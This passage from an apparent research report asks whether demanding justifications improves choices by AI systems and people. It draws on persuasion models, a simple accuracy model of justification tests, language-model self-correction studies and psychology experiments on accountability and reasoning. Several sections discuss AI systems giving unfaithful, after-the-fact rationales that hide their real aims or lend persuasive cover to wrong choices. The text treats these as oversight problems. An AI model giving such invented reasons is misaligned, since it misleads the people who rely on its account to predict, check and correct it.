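A rationale can also mislead by leaving out facts. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, imagine an election with ten voters. Someone who knows all their views tells you that three of them support candidate A. This suggests that A will probably win if it comes from a friend, but it is weak evidence if it comes from someone who would argue for A whatever the facts, because he will have picked those three on purpose. Checking each statement would not help, since all three voters do support A. A system that composes its case after settling on an experiment is like the second speaker, so its reader needs to allow for the facts it left out.

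### Whether right choices are easier to defend

Let *t* be the chance that a right choice passes the justification test, and *f* the chance that a wrong one does. The test can distinguish right choices from wrong ones only if *t* is greater than *f*. In the Putnam experiment, which involved solutions rather than choices, *t* was 0.96 and *f* was 0.22.

One reason to expect a gap is that inventing a convincing story is harder than telling a true one. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested this with people who had taken a course in game theory. Participants said whether they usually went to bed before midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then learned that they could enter a lottery if they answered the same questions in a way that obeyed six rules, such as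 one linking late nights and cheesecake to an odd birthday. Nobody would check whether these answers were true. Only two of the eight combinations of answers obeyed all the rules.

A perfect reasoner would always find one of the two. In one version with 126 participants, 81% of those whose original answers already obeyed the rules gave acceptable answers the second time, but only 34% of the others did. In a larger version, successful participants with acceptable original answers took a median of 125 seconds, compared with 317 for those who had to invent answers without useful guidance from the rules. These people were misreporting facts about themselves, not explaining decisions, but the experiment shows that a test can sort people even when nobody can verify their answers.

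The gap shrinks when people can learn from the rules how to pass. Glazer and Rubinstein quote a man who was turned away from a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess told him he could get in only if he was meeting a friend inside, so he said he was. A laboratory that publishes its criteria for an acceptable rationale similarly risks receiving rationales invented to meet them.

In their model, some tests also work only if deserving people say false things. Suppose a listener wants to accept anyone who agrees with him on at least two of three issues, but he announces rules that require complete agreement. The rules prompt a speaker who agrees on two issues to misreport the third, and she passes. A speaker who agrees on only one issue changes one answer but still falls short of complete agreement. No set of rules in the model can accept exactly the same people while letting all of them pass truthfully.

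All this depends on speakers finding it hard to invent reasons, and language models may not find it hard. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56.2 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. At that ratio, if the models rejected 5% of right answers, they would pass about three-quarters of wrong ones.

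A listener can widen the gap by deciding in advance which reasons will count. In another example from their 2006 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein suppose that five independent facts bear on a request, each as likely to favour it as not. The listener should agree if at least three favour it, but the speaker can prove only two. If the listener accepts any two, she makes a mistake in 10 of the 32 possible cases, always by agreeing when she shouldn't. She can do better by dividing the facts beforehand into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring two from the same group. Whenever at least three facts favour the request, two of them must be in the same group, so she still agrees whenever she should. Her mistakes fall to 4 of the 32 cases, the fewest possible under any rule. In the notation above, *t* stays at 1 while *f* drops from 0.625 to 0.25.

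Unpredictable questions can help too. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a listener who can check only one of two facts. Choosing at random is often critical, because a speaker who knows which fact will be checked can lie freely about the other. *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (2014) extends the point to conversations, where follow-up questions are useful only if the speaker can't predict them.

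### When no good reason turns up

A failed search for a justification makes no difference unless it stops the decider from going ahead. Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013), in *Rationalization*, model this with a person called Dee, who has preferences and a set of rationales, each of which ranks the options. She picks the option she likes best among those that at least one rationale ranks first. A manager like Dee might have the opportunity and incentive to commit fraud, but hold back because she can't find a convincing excuse. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, uses a similar constraint to explain findings on charitable giving, discrimination and bribery.

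In Dee's case, an option becomes harder to justify as the number of alternatives grows. A rationale that ranks A first among five options also ranks it above B, but a rationale that ranks A above B may not rank it above the other three. Asking the system to defend A against every rival is therefore a stricter test than asking it to defend A against B alone, and a stricter test may stop more right choices as well as more wrong ones.

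Language models often fail to improve their answers by reviewing them. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models reviewed their own answers to materials science questions and changed 342 for the worse and 233 for the better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticized the answer for a fault it didn't have. In 56.1% of the cases where a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had repeated it. Experiments on people test more directly whether having to give reasons makes them reconsider.

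### The arithmetic of a justification test

A simple model shows how these pieces combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the accuracy of the first choice, and *q* the accuracy of the choice made after a failure. With the test in place, accuracy becomes

*pt* + *q*[*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The first term counts the right choices that pass. The square brackets contain all the choices that fail, of which a share *q* come out right in the end. Subtracting *p* shows that the test raises accuracy exactly when

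(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*q* > *p*(1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)

The left side represents the wrong choices that the test stops and a second choice corrects, and the right side represents the correct choices that the test stops and a second choice replaces with wrong ones.

In the three cases below, *q* is 0.5. The last column shows how confident an audience should be in a choice that has passed.

| Case | *p* | *t* | *f* | Accuracy with the test | Warranted confidence after a pass |
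|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful test | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Fluent rationalizer | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.595 | 0.60 |
| Skill that is hard to put into words | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

In the case where the test is useful, 60 of every 100 first choices are right. The test stops 6 of these and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Half of the 26 replacement choices are right, so the number of right choices rises from 60 to 67 (54 + 13). A fluent rationalizer can defend almost any choice, so the test changes few decisions and slightly lowers accuracy. When a decider's skill is hard to put into words, the test stops 40 of every 100 choices, whether or not they are right. Only half of the replacements are right, and accuracy falls by eight points.

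When *t* equals *f*, accuracy is an average of *p* and *q*, weighted by the share of choices that pass. Such a test lowers accuracy if second choices are worse than first ones. If nothing passes, accuracy is *q*. A test can reject everything by accident. *VerifierBench* (2026) studied programs that language models wrote to check the work of AI agents, and found that programs that rejected everything produced 87.9% to 96.0% of the wrongful rejections.

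The model also shows a gap in the original argument, because the test can lower accuracy even when good reasons are easier to find for right choices and failure leads to a new choice. Suppose a decider is right 90% of the time, the test passes 90% of her right choices and 80% of her wrong ones, and *q* is 0.5. Her accuracy falls to 86.5%, because she has far more right choices to lose than wrong ones to correct. At this *q*, the test would help her only if it stopped wrong choices at more than nine times the rate of right ones. For a decider who is right 60% of the time, the rate would only have to be more than one and a half times as high.

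The confidence warranted by a pass is

*pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

This is the share of passing choices that are right. For the fluent rationalizer it is 0.60, the same as before anyone heard a reason. An audience that mistakes the fluent rationalizer for the useful test will have a confidence of 0.73, which is 13 points too high. This gap measures persuasive cover, but only studies of real audiences can show how often people make the mistake.

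How much confidence a pass warrants also depends on how often the decider is right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for the special case in which every right answer passes, and shows that a passing answer is more likely to be wrong when it comes from a weaker model. If a decider who was right 30% of the time passed the useful test, the confidence warranted in that answer would be 0.44.

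### When the second choice depends on the first

In the model, a second choice is equally likely to be right whether the first one was right or wrong. This assumption fails when there are only two experiments and rejecting A means running B, because rejecting a right choice then always produces a wrong one, and vice versa. Accuracy becomes *pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), which gives 0.74 for the useful test, 0.59 for the fluent rationalizer and 0.54 for the skill that is hard to put into words.

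A more general version needs only two numbers: the chance *K* that a right choice is still right at the end, and the chance *C* that a wrong one ends up corrected. Accuracy after one round is *pK* + (1 − *p*)*C*. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) divided language models' ability to revise their own answers in this way, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens over repeated rounds. If *K* and *C* stay constant and *K* is larger, accuracy moves towards

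*U* = *C* / (1 − *K* + *C*)

wherever it started. Revision therefore helps only a decider whose accuracy is below *U*. With *q* back at 0.5, the useful test has a *K* of 0.95 and a *C* of 0.25, so *U* is 0.83, and a second round would raise accuracy from 0.67 to 0.72. In the other two cases *U* is 0.5, and every further round does more damage.

Yang and colleagues compared the formula with five rounds of revision by eight models on eight sets of questions, and the formula closely matched the results. The models are now old, and the researchers only repeated the question without requiring reasons, so the study supports the formula but provides little evidence about justification.

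*K* and *C* can vary greatly for the same model. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked models to revise their answers to logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 17.9% of its answers and spoiled none. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75% and spoiled 13.25%. Revision tended to help more on reasoning tasks that two other models rated as easier to check (rank correlation 0.65).

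The decider could instead keep trying until an answer passes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that accuracy then approaches the share of passing answers that are right, which is the warranted confidence in the table. Accuracy for the skill that is hard to put into words would stay at 0.70, so its loss in the table came entirely from the poorer second choices. But this assumes that each new attempt is as good as the first. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that in programming, easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false. If false passes are harmful, further attempts can do more harm than good.

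### Where faithfulness is still needed

None of these formulas has a term for faithfulness, so two systems with the same *p*, *t*, *f* and *q* will be equally accurate even if one's stated reasons describe its decision process exactly and the other's are entirely invented. But besides improving the current decision, a laboratory needs rationales for four purposes that require them to be faithful.

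A false account of a decision can mislead people who use it to predict what the decider will do next. In the model by Cherepanov and colleagues, Dee prefers a movie to work, and work to visiting a relative in hospital. When she can choose only between work and the movie, she goes to the movie and tells herself that work isn't pressing. When she can also visit the hospital, anyone who believed her would expect her to go, since by her own account the visit matters more than the movie. She stays at work instead, because she can no longer justify the movie but can still avoid the hospital by deciding that work is pressing after all. The laboratory's system is just as hard to predict. If its stated reason is cleaner data but it really favours proposals that change one thing at a time, people who rely on that reason will wrongly expect it to favour a proposal that cleans the data and changes three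 other things.

Faithfulness also matters when nobody can check the reasons. Suppose the system says that projects like B usually disappoint. That impression deserves some weight if it drove the choice and the system has a good record, but it adds no evidence beyond that record if the system made it up afterwards. The lottery experiment showed that unverifiable claims can be informative when they are difficult to invent, but inventing them is not difficult for a system that can write a good case for either experiment.

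A third purpose is detecting hidden aims. Cherepanov and colleagues discuss a 1979 study by Snyder and colleagues, in which people could watch a movie alone or with someone in a wheelchair. People tended to choose company when the movie was the same either way, but to watch alone when the movies differed. One interpretation is that they wanted to avoid the disabled person and a different movie gave them an acceptable excuse. Cherepanov and colleagues show that the choices also fit other preferences, so the pattern doesn't prove avoidance. But a justification test would be even less informative, because "I prefer this movie" is a good reason whether or not it is the real one.

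Finally, people need to know the real cause of a choice to repair the process that produced it. Suppose the research changes, and proposals that alter one thing at a time no longer do well. A justification test might catch some of the system's bad picks, but the system would keep making them. If the laboratory believed the stated reason, it might give the system better information about errors in the data, which wouldn't change the picks.

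## When having to give reasons corrects people's errors

A justification test can improve choices only if wrong choices are harder to defend than right ones, and if people give up choices they can't defend. Psychologists have studied both points, often under the name "accountability", which means expecting to have to justify oneself to somebody. Their results look contradictory, because people who expected to explain themselves weighed the evidence more evenly in some experiments but held more firmly to their existing positions in others. In a 1979 study by Fox and Staw, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

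### Reasons written before taking a position, and after

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) thought timing and audience might explain the difference. They asked 325 people about four controversial policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. Some people believed their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions in a taped conversation with another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Some people wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a set of scales, and others wrote them down afterwards.

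Coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many sides of a question a writer recognizes and how well she relates them to each other. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1, while someone who thought that some crimes deserve the death penalty but also worried about executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Expected listener | Average complexity, thoughts written first | Average complexity, position taken first |
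|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people expected to face a listener whose views they didn't know, their thinking became more complex if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and simpler if they did so afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues attribute the increase to "preemptive self-criticism", in which people who can't tell what the listener believes try to anticipate objections from every side, and the decrease to "defensive bolstering", in which people collect reasons why they are right. People with no listener scored about the same whether they wrote before or after taking a position, so taking a position was not enough to cause bolstering.

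People who knew the listener's politics could simply agree with the listener. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, those who wrote before taking a position averaged 5.49 for a liberal listener and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 for no listener. This shift largely disappeared when people took their positions first, which surprised the researchers. They infer that people moved towards the listener by thinking through the listener's point of view rather than automatically. Someone who moved this way and then cited only the merits of the policy would be giving an unfaithful rationale, but the researchers did not ask people why they held their positions.

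The thoughts also matched people's positions more closely when they were written after taking a position. The correlation between the number of liberal thoughts and the liberalism of the position was 0.74 for people who wrote their thoughts afterwards and 0.60 for those who wrote them beforehand. So a close fit between someone's reasons and their decision doesn't show that the reasons came first.

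These results measure the complexity of people's thinking, not its accuracy. Questions like whether to abolish the death penalty have no correct answer to score against, and even the highest average, 2.05, is well short of the score for seeing two sides of an issue. In earlier experiments by Tetlock that did score judgments against a standard, people who expected to justify their judgments were less swayed by first impressions and less overconfident when predicting other people's behaviour. But complex thinking can also lead to errors. A chapter from the US National Academies reports that accountability made probability estimates better calibrated in some studies, but in others it made people more easily distracted by uninformative details, more open to specious reasoning, and more willing to keep putting money into failing projects.

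Having to give reasons may help more if people know about it before they see the evidence, not just before they take a position. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, people who read the evidence from a murder trial processed it more carefully only if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict. This fits the lawsuit experiments by Simon and colleagues, in which students' views of the arguments had mostly shifted before they gave a verdict.

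In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability weakens biases, strengthens them or has no effect. They concluded that it encourages self-critical thought mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, want accuracy, care about how people reached their judgments, and have a legitimate reason to ask. These conditions are hard to meet. For example, a researcher who must justify his choice of experiment to the head of the laboratory can easily satisfy her if she has already told her staff that she favours cleaner data. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that some people move towards an audience's views and then "snap back" once the audience has gone. In that case, having to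 give reasons changes only what people say.

### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

An organization can judge people by how they reach decisions (process accountability) or by how the decisions turn out (outcome accountability). Most researchers had come to prefer process accountability because, in laboratory studies, outcome accountability often made people anxious and simplified their thinking. Those studies mostly used stable tasks and lasted a single session. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the two over a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015.

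The researchers gave everyone in the main experiment the same forecasting training, then randomly assigned them to one of three evaluation systems. They told the outcome group that only accuracy counted. The process group instead received a monthly score. Half of it was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half was based on other trained forecasters' ratings of how useful the written justifications were and how well they applied the training. The hybrid group's evaluation gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

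Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. If she gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, her score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The gap between the outcome and process groups was smaller when forecasters were scored individually, and it appeared mainly on questions asked later in the tournament.

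Rewarding people for good reasoning therefore produced worse forecasts than rewarding them for being right. But all three groups could write justifications and learned how their questions turned out, so the experiment does not compare giving reasons with giving none. In a separate comparison, forecasters scored 0.282 with outcome accountability and 0.411 with no accountability. This is weak evidence because, as the researchers concede, the two groups were poorly matched and not randomly assigned. The people without accountability also received no feedback on their forecasts, which could explain much of the gap.

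Justifications from the process group led readers to change their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes made the forecast more accurate, so the justifications did not generally mislead the readers they persuaded. The average improvement per change was similar for each group. The process group was more persuasive, but its own forecasts were less accurate than the outcome group's.

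In every group, forecasters who said they had used the training guidelines made better predictions, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worst. Chang and colleagues suggest that process accountability encourages people to stick to standard practice when a different approach is needed. They caution that they tried only one version of each system and that better guidelines might have changed the result.

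### Judging one's own argument and a stranger's

In 2011, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed an explanation for why people are poor critics of their own reasons. According to their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to decide whether to be persuaded by them, rather than to correct a lone thinker's intuitions. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier predicts from this that people who produce arguments will be biased towards their own side and easily satisfied with the arguments they find, while people who evaluate arguments against their views will be demanding, but fair enough to recognize a good one.

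Being easily satisfied with one's own reasons can save effort. In Mercier's example, Martin wants to rent an apartment in Brooklyn and tells Sarah that it would shorten his commute. She could object in many ways, so it is more efficient for him to wait for her objection than to prepare for them all. If she says that her own commute would be longer, he can reply that she goes to work only twice a week. On this account, other people's replies are meant to expose the errors in a one-sided case, and someone who reasons alone gets no replies.

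The psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that people often construct arguments for answers they reached intuitively. He also accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that people have since used it for other purposes. Whatever reasoning evolved for, whether having to give reasons corrects errors depends on how often people who justify an answer notice that the justification fails.

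Mercier debated this point online with Zoe Chance in 2011. Chance and Norton's *I read Playboy for the articles* had examined how people excuse questionable choices, such as picking a magazine's swimsuit issue and saying they wanted the articles. Mercier argued that rationalizing is better than nothing, because people who can't find a good argument for what they are about to do may change their minds, and others can attack any bad argument they voice. Chance replied that the benefit then comes from the rationalization's failure, and that thinking clearly from the start would be better. She added that people never voice most of their rationalizations, and that claims like "I bought it for the articles" are hard to disprove.

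Chance is right that clear thinking would be better, but this doesn't count against asking for reasons when the alternative is an unexamined choice. Her doubt about whether rationalizations get corrected is more serious, and *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) provides relevant evidence. The researchers gave 174 people five short logic problems and asked for quick, intuitive answers. They then asked everyone to write an argument for each answer and let them change their answers. Finally, they showed people the problems again, each with an answer and an argument attributed to another participant. For one problem, the answer and argument were actually the participant's own, and the researchers said that the participant had originally given a different answer.

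Later, 46% of the participants said they had noticed a switch. The researchers focused on 86 who had not. On the problem where the switch was made, writing an argument had not helped these people. Those whose quick answer was right changed it 24% of the time, and those whose quick answer was wrong changed it 20% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. When they saw their own arguments presented as a stranger's, they rejected 43% of those for right answers and 69% of those for wrong ones. An earlier experiment with 237 people, which did not collect quick answers, found similar rates of 41% and 66%.

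When people justified their own answers, right answers passed the justification test with probability *t* = 0.76 and wrong answers with probability *f* = 0.80, so the test did not screen out errors. When people judged what they took to be someone else's argument, *t* was 0.57 and *f* was 0.31. That test rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, although it still rejected 43% of right answers.

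Accuracy on this problem rose from 43% before the trick to 64% after it, but the study's design caused part of this gain. The researchers told people who had been wrong that they had given the right answer, so these people only had to reject their own argument to be correct. If participants had rejected the same share of arguments at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 51%. The remaining 13 points reflect participants' ability to tell good arguments from bad.

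Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises another doubt. The researchers excluded people who noticed the trick, who tended to be better at the problems, so the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention. Inattention could explain why they failed to recognize their own arguments, but not why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

The trick also led people to think both that the argument was someone else's and that it contradicted their own answer. Trouche and colleagues point out that people are also lenient towards other people's arguments when they agree with the conclusion, so disagreement may matter more than authorship. The head of the laboratory would then be a poor check on the case for experiment A if she already wanted to run it.

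Distrust of the speaker seems to matter less. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that attributed equally strong arguments to highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated them. Mercier and Sperber do expect a speaker's status to affect how hard people try to understand an argument. The experiment supports the idea that people can judge an argument separately from its source, but it did not vary whether the reasons were the speaker's real ones.

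### When a good argument changes minds

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested whether a single argument can get people to replace a wrong answer with the right one. They gave 42 students in Paris three misleading puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After answering each puzzle, the students read a short printed argument by an earlier participant for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

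Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched to it 45% of the time. No student with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Students couldn't tell from the printed page how confident the author had been, so the author's confidence can't explain the switches.

In two further experiments, adults and 10-year-olds solved problems alone and then in groups. The member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants then solved new problems of the same kind on their own, so they had apparently understood the argument and not just copied the answer. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier tested this more directly in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. In large groups, the counterintuitive right answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could discuss it, but spread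 little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

The gains can be large. In a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil, groups solved a well-known logic puzzle 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for people working alone. But good arguments don't always persuade people, even in mathematics. In a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs of people worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong.

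These problems suit argument because anyone who understands the right answer can demonstrate it. Questions of perception or general knowledge have right answers but no proofs, and researchers can predict a group's decision on them fairly well by weighting each member's opinion by her confidence. The choice between experiments A and B is closer to these questions, since nobody can prove either case in advance. A group may also agree too soon. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, concludes that discussion helps when people share a goal but disagree about something. If everyone starts on the same side, they keep adding supporting arguments without much scrutiny and may become more extreme.

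### Asking for reasons against, or for an explanation

A person working alone can supply some of the missing disagreement when asked. In 1980, the psychologists Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people general knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how likely their chosen answer was to be right. People are usually overconfident on such questions. In the second of two experiments, participants chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer made people's confidence more accurate, but writing only a supporting reason did not, which suggests that they already had supporting reasons in mind.

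These people had already chosen, so asking for the right kind of reasons can still help after a choice. The improvement was in confidence, though, so the experiment shows that people can learn to doubt a wrong answer this way but doesn't show that they will find the right one.

Lord, Lepper and Preston tried a similar remedy in 1984 with supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who read about one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. People who read such mixed evidence tend to find fault with the study that contradicts them and end up more convinced than before. Telling participants to be objective and unbiased did not help. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had been the opposite. Telling people to be fair seems to fail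 because they already believe they are, while a specific question gives them something to check.

A different approach is to ask people how a policy works instead of why they favour it. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain step by step how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Afterwards, people rated their own understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for their positions did not make people more moderate. The proposed explanation is that anyone can list reasons, if only by citing values or slogans, but trying to explain how a policy works exposes gaps in a person's knowledge.

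Only part of this result has held up. In 2021, Crawford and Ruscio published three replications whose plans they had registered before collecting data. People who tried to explain a policy again reported understanding it less well, but their positions did not become more moderate. Explaining a mechanism seems to show people their ignorance more reliably than it changes their opinions. Becoming more moderate also wouldn't necessarily make their opinions more accurate.

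### What made the difference, and whether the reasons were real

None of these experiments measured whether the reasons people gave were unfaithful. Tetlock and colleagues scored how complex the reasons were, and Chang and colleagues scored forecasts and how persuasive the justifications were. The puzzle experiments recorded which answers people accepted, not how the people arguing for those answers had reached them. The 2016 logic experiment comes closest, because people gave a quick answer before writing an argument, and most then kept it. Their arguments were largely post-hoc, though not necessarily unfaithful.

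Still, some of the experiments show that a reason can improve judgment without having caused the choice. When Koriat and colleagues asked for a reason against an answer, giving one helped, even though that reason clearly had not produced the answer and nobody presented it as the cause. Likewise, a student could learn from a printed argument that the ball costs 5 cents without knowing how the argument's author had solved the puzzle. No one has tested whether false claims about the cause do additional harm, for instance by making people more attached to their choices.

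The evidence is strongest for having someone else check a person's argument, since those experiments used problems with known right answers. It is weaker for asking for reasons before people commit to a choice and for keeping the audience's views unknown, because the main experiment on both measured only the complexity of people's thinking. Writing reasons against a choice made people's confidence more accurate, even when they had already chosen. All four methods may work by making someone look for problems with a choice rather than support for it. An unknown listener might object from any side, a critic with a different answer has a motive to object, and a person who must write a reason against her own choice has to come up with an objection herself.

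If this is correct, asking the system to defend A is the least useful request the laboratory could make. The laboratory would do better to ask for the strongest case against A, and to give the case for A to a reviewer who prefers B. These experiments can't show whether an AI system would respond as people do, but the reviewer could help even if the system didn't. How much she helps depends on how much of the case she can check, and on whether the knowledge behind the original choice is lost when it is put into words.

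## When putting reasons into words makes judgment worse

Looking for reasons can also lead people away from a good choice. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), imagine people who like a Monet painting on sight. When they try to say why, they notice that some of the colours are not very pleasing and that a haystack is a rather boring subject. These thoughts are easy to put into words, but they may have had little to do with the first reaction. Someone who takes them seriously may decide that she doesn't much like the painting.

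Wilson and colleagues assume that people often weigh the features of their options quite well without knowing how. When people have to give reasons, they pick features that are easy to name and sound like plausible causes, as participants in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did. They then give those features more weight than before, overlook others that had mattered more, and change their minds if the new weighting favours a different option.

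A false explanation of one preference can therefore cause the next. The woman's reasons misdescribe why she liked the painting, but they correctly explain why she stopped liking it, even though her judgment may have become worse.

In the calculation for the justification test, a decider gave up good choices because she couldn't defend them. In the cases in this section, she finds reasons easily, but they support a different choice.

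### Jams, courses and posters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether giving reasons worsens judgment by having 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Experts had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory methods. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of the students who gave reasons for their jam preferences had a correlation of only 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for the other students, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Newell and Shanks.

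In a second study, 243 students chose courses for the following semester. Some analysed their reasons first, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. The experts were students who had evaluated the courses. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons drew attention to poor criteria, whereas rating many attributes made the courses seem more alike.

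A student who prefers the jam that experts rank 32nd hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues accept this, so in their next experiment they let people judge their own choices later. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. They all rated the posters and then, to their surprise, got to choose one to take home.

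Of the 21 women who had not given reasons, 20 took one of the two paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. The researchers telephoned most of them about 25 days later and asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a scale combining their answers, where the overall average was about zero, the women who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26.

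The written reasons fit the proposed mechanism. The women gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although women who had not given reasons didn't much like these posters. The reasons for and against the paintings were more evenly balanced. Each woman's ratings also closely followed the attitude her reasons implied, with an average correlation of 0.93. Just before choosing, the women who had given reasons liked the poster they would pick at least as much as the other women liked theirs, so their dissatisfaction must have come later. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the reasons faded from memory and the women went back to their usual way of judging pictures.

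### How much of the harm the reasons explain

Newell and Shanks suspect that students in the jam study may have kept their ratings in line with their reasons because they expected the researchers to check. The poster study largely avoids this problem. The researchers told the women they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter threw the sheets into a bin. The women then chose in private and took their posters rolled up, so the experimenter couldn't see which ones they picked.

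Fading memory is another possible explanation for the jam result, because most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their preferences and may no longer have remembered the tastes well. Newell and Shanks point out that five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely. Five students are too few to settle the question. Fading memory can't explain the poster result, though, because the women wrote their reasons with the posters in front of them.

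The poster study has its own weaknesses. Among women who chose a painting, those who gave reasons were also less satisfied than those who didn't (−0.10 against 0.23). The mechanism explains this only if giving reasons changed their choice. Some of them may have switched between the Monet and the Van Gogh, but the researchers couldn't tell because they hadn't measured anyone's preferences beforehand. For the same reason, the return to an earlier preference is a plausible inference, not an observation.

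Giving reasons seemed to do less harm to people who knew more about the subject. Among women who had taken few art courses, later satisfaction averaged −0.54 for those who gave reasons and 0.21 for those who didn't. Among women who had taken more courses, the averages were −0.02 and 0.14. The difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant, but it matches an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their views after analysing their reasons and knowledgeable people did not. Wilson and colleagues think that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs, so whichever reason comes to mind tends to support the view they already hold.

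A wrong reason also does no harm if it supports the same judgment as the feeling. Someone who likes a painting and mistakenly thinks the colours are why will go on liking it. Wilson and colleagues add that there are so few plausible reasons for liking or disliking a simple object, such as a can opener, that people will probably identify the real ones. They also think people would do well to disrupt some first reactions, such as racial prejudice, by examining their reasons.

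Their results also don't imply that people choose best without thinking at all. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made a similar claim. In one of their experiments, 60% of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after a distracting task, compared with 25% after conscious deliberation. Newell and Shanks report that many researchers failed to reproduce this advantage, and that in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% picked the best option whichever way they made the decision. This is good evidence against relying on unconscious thought, but these experiments didn't test whether writing down reasons can shift a choice, because the people who deliberated did not have to write any.

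### Predicting games and recognizing faces

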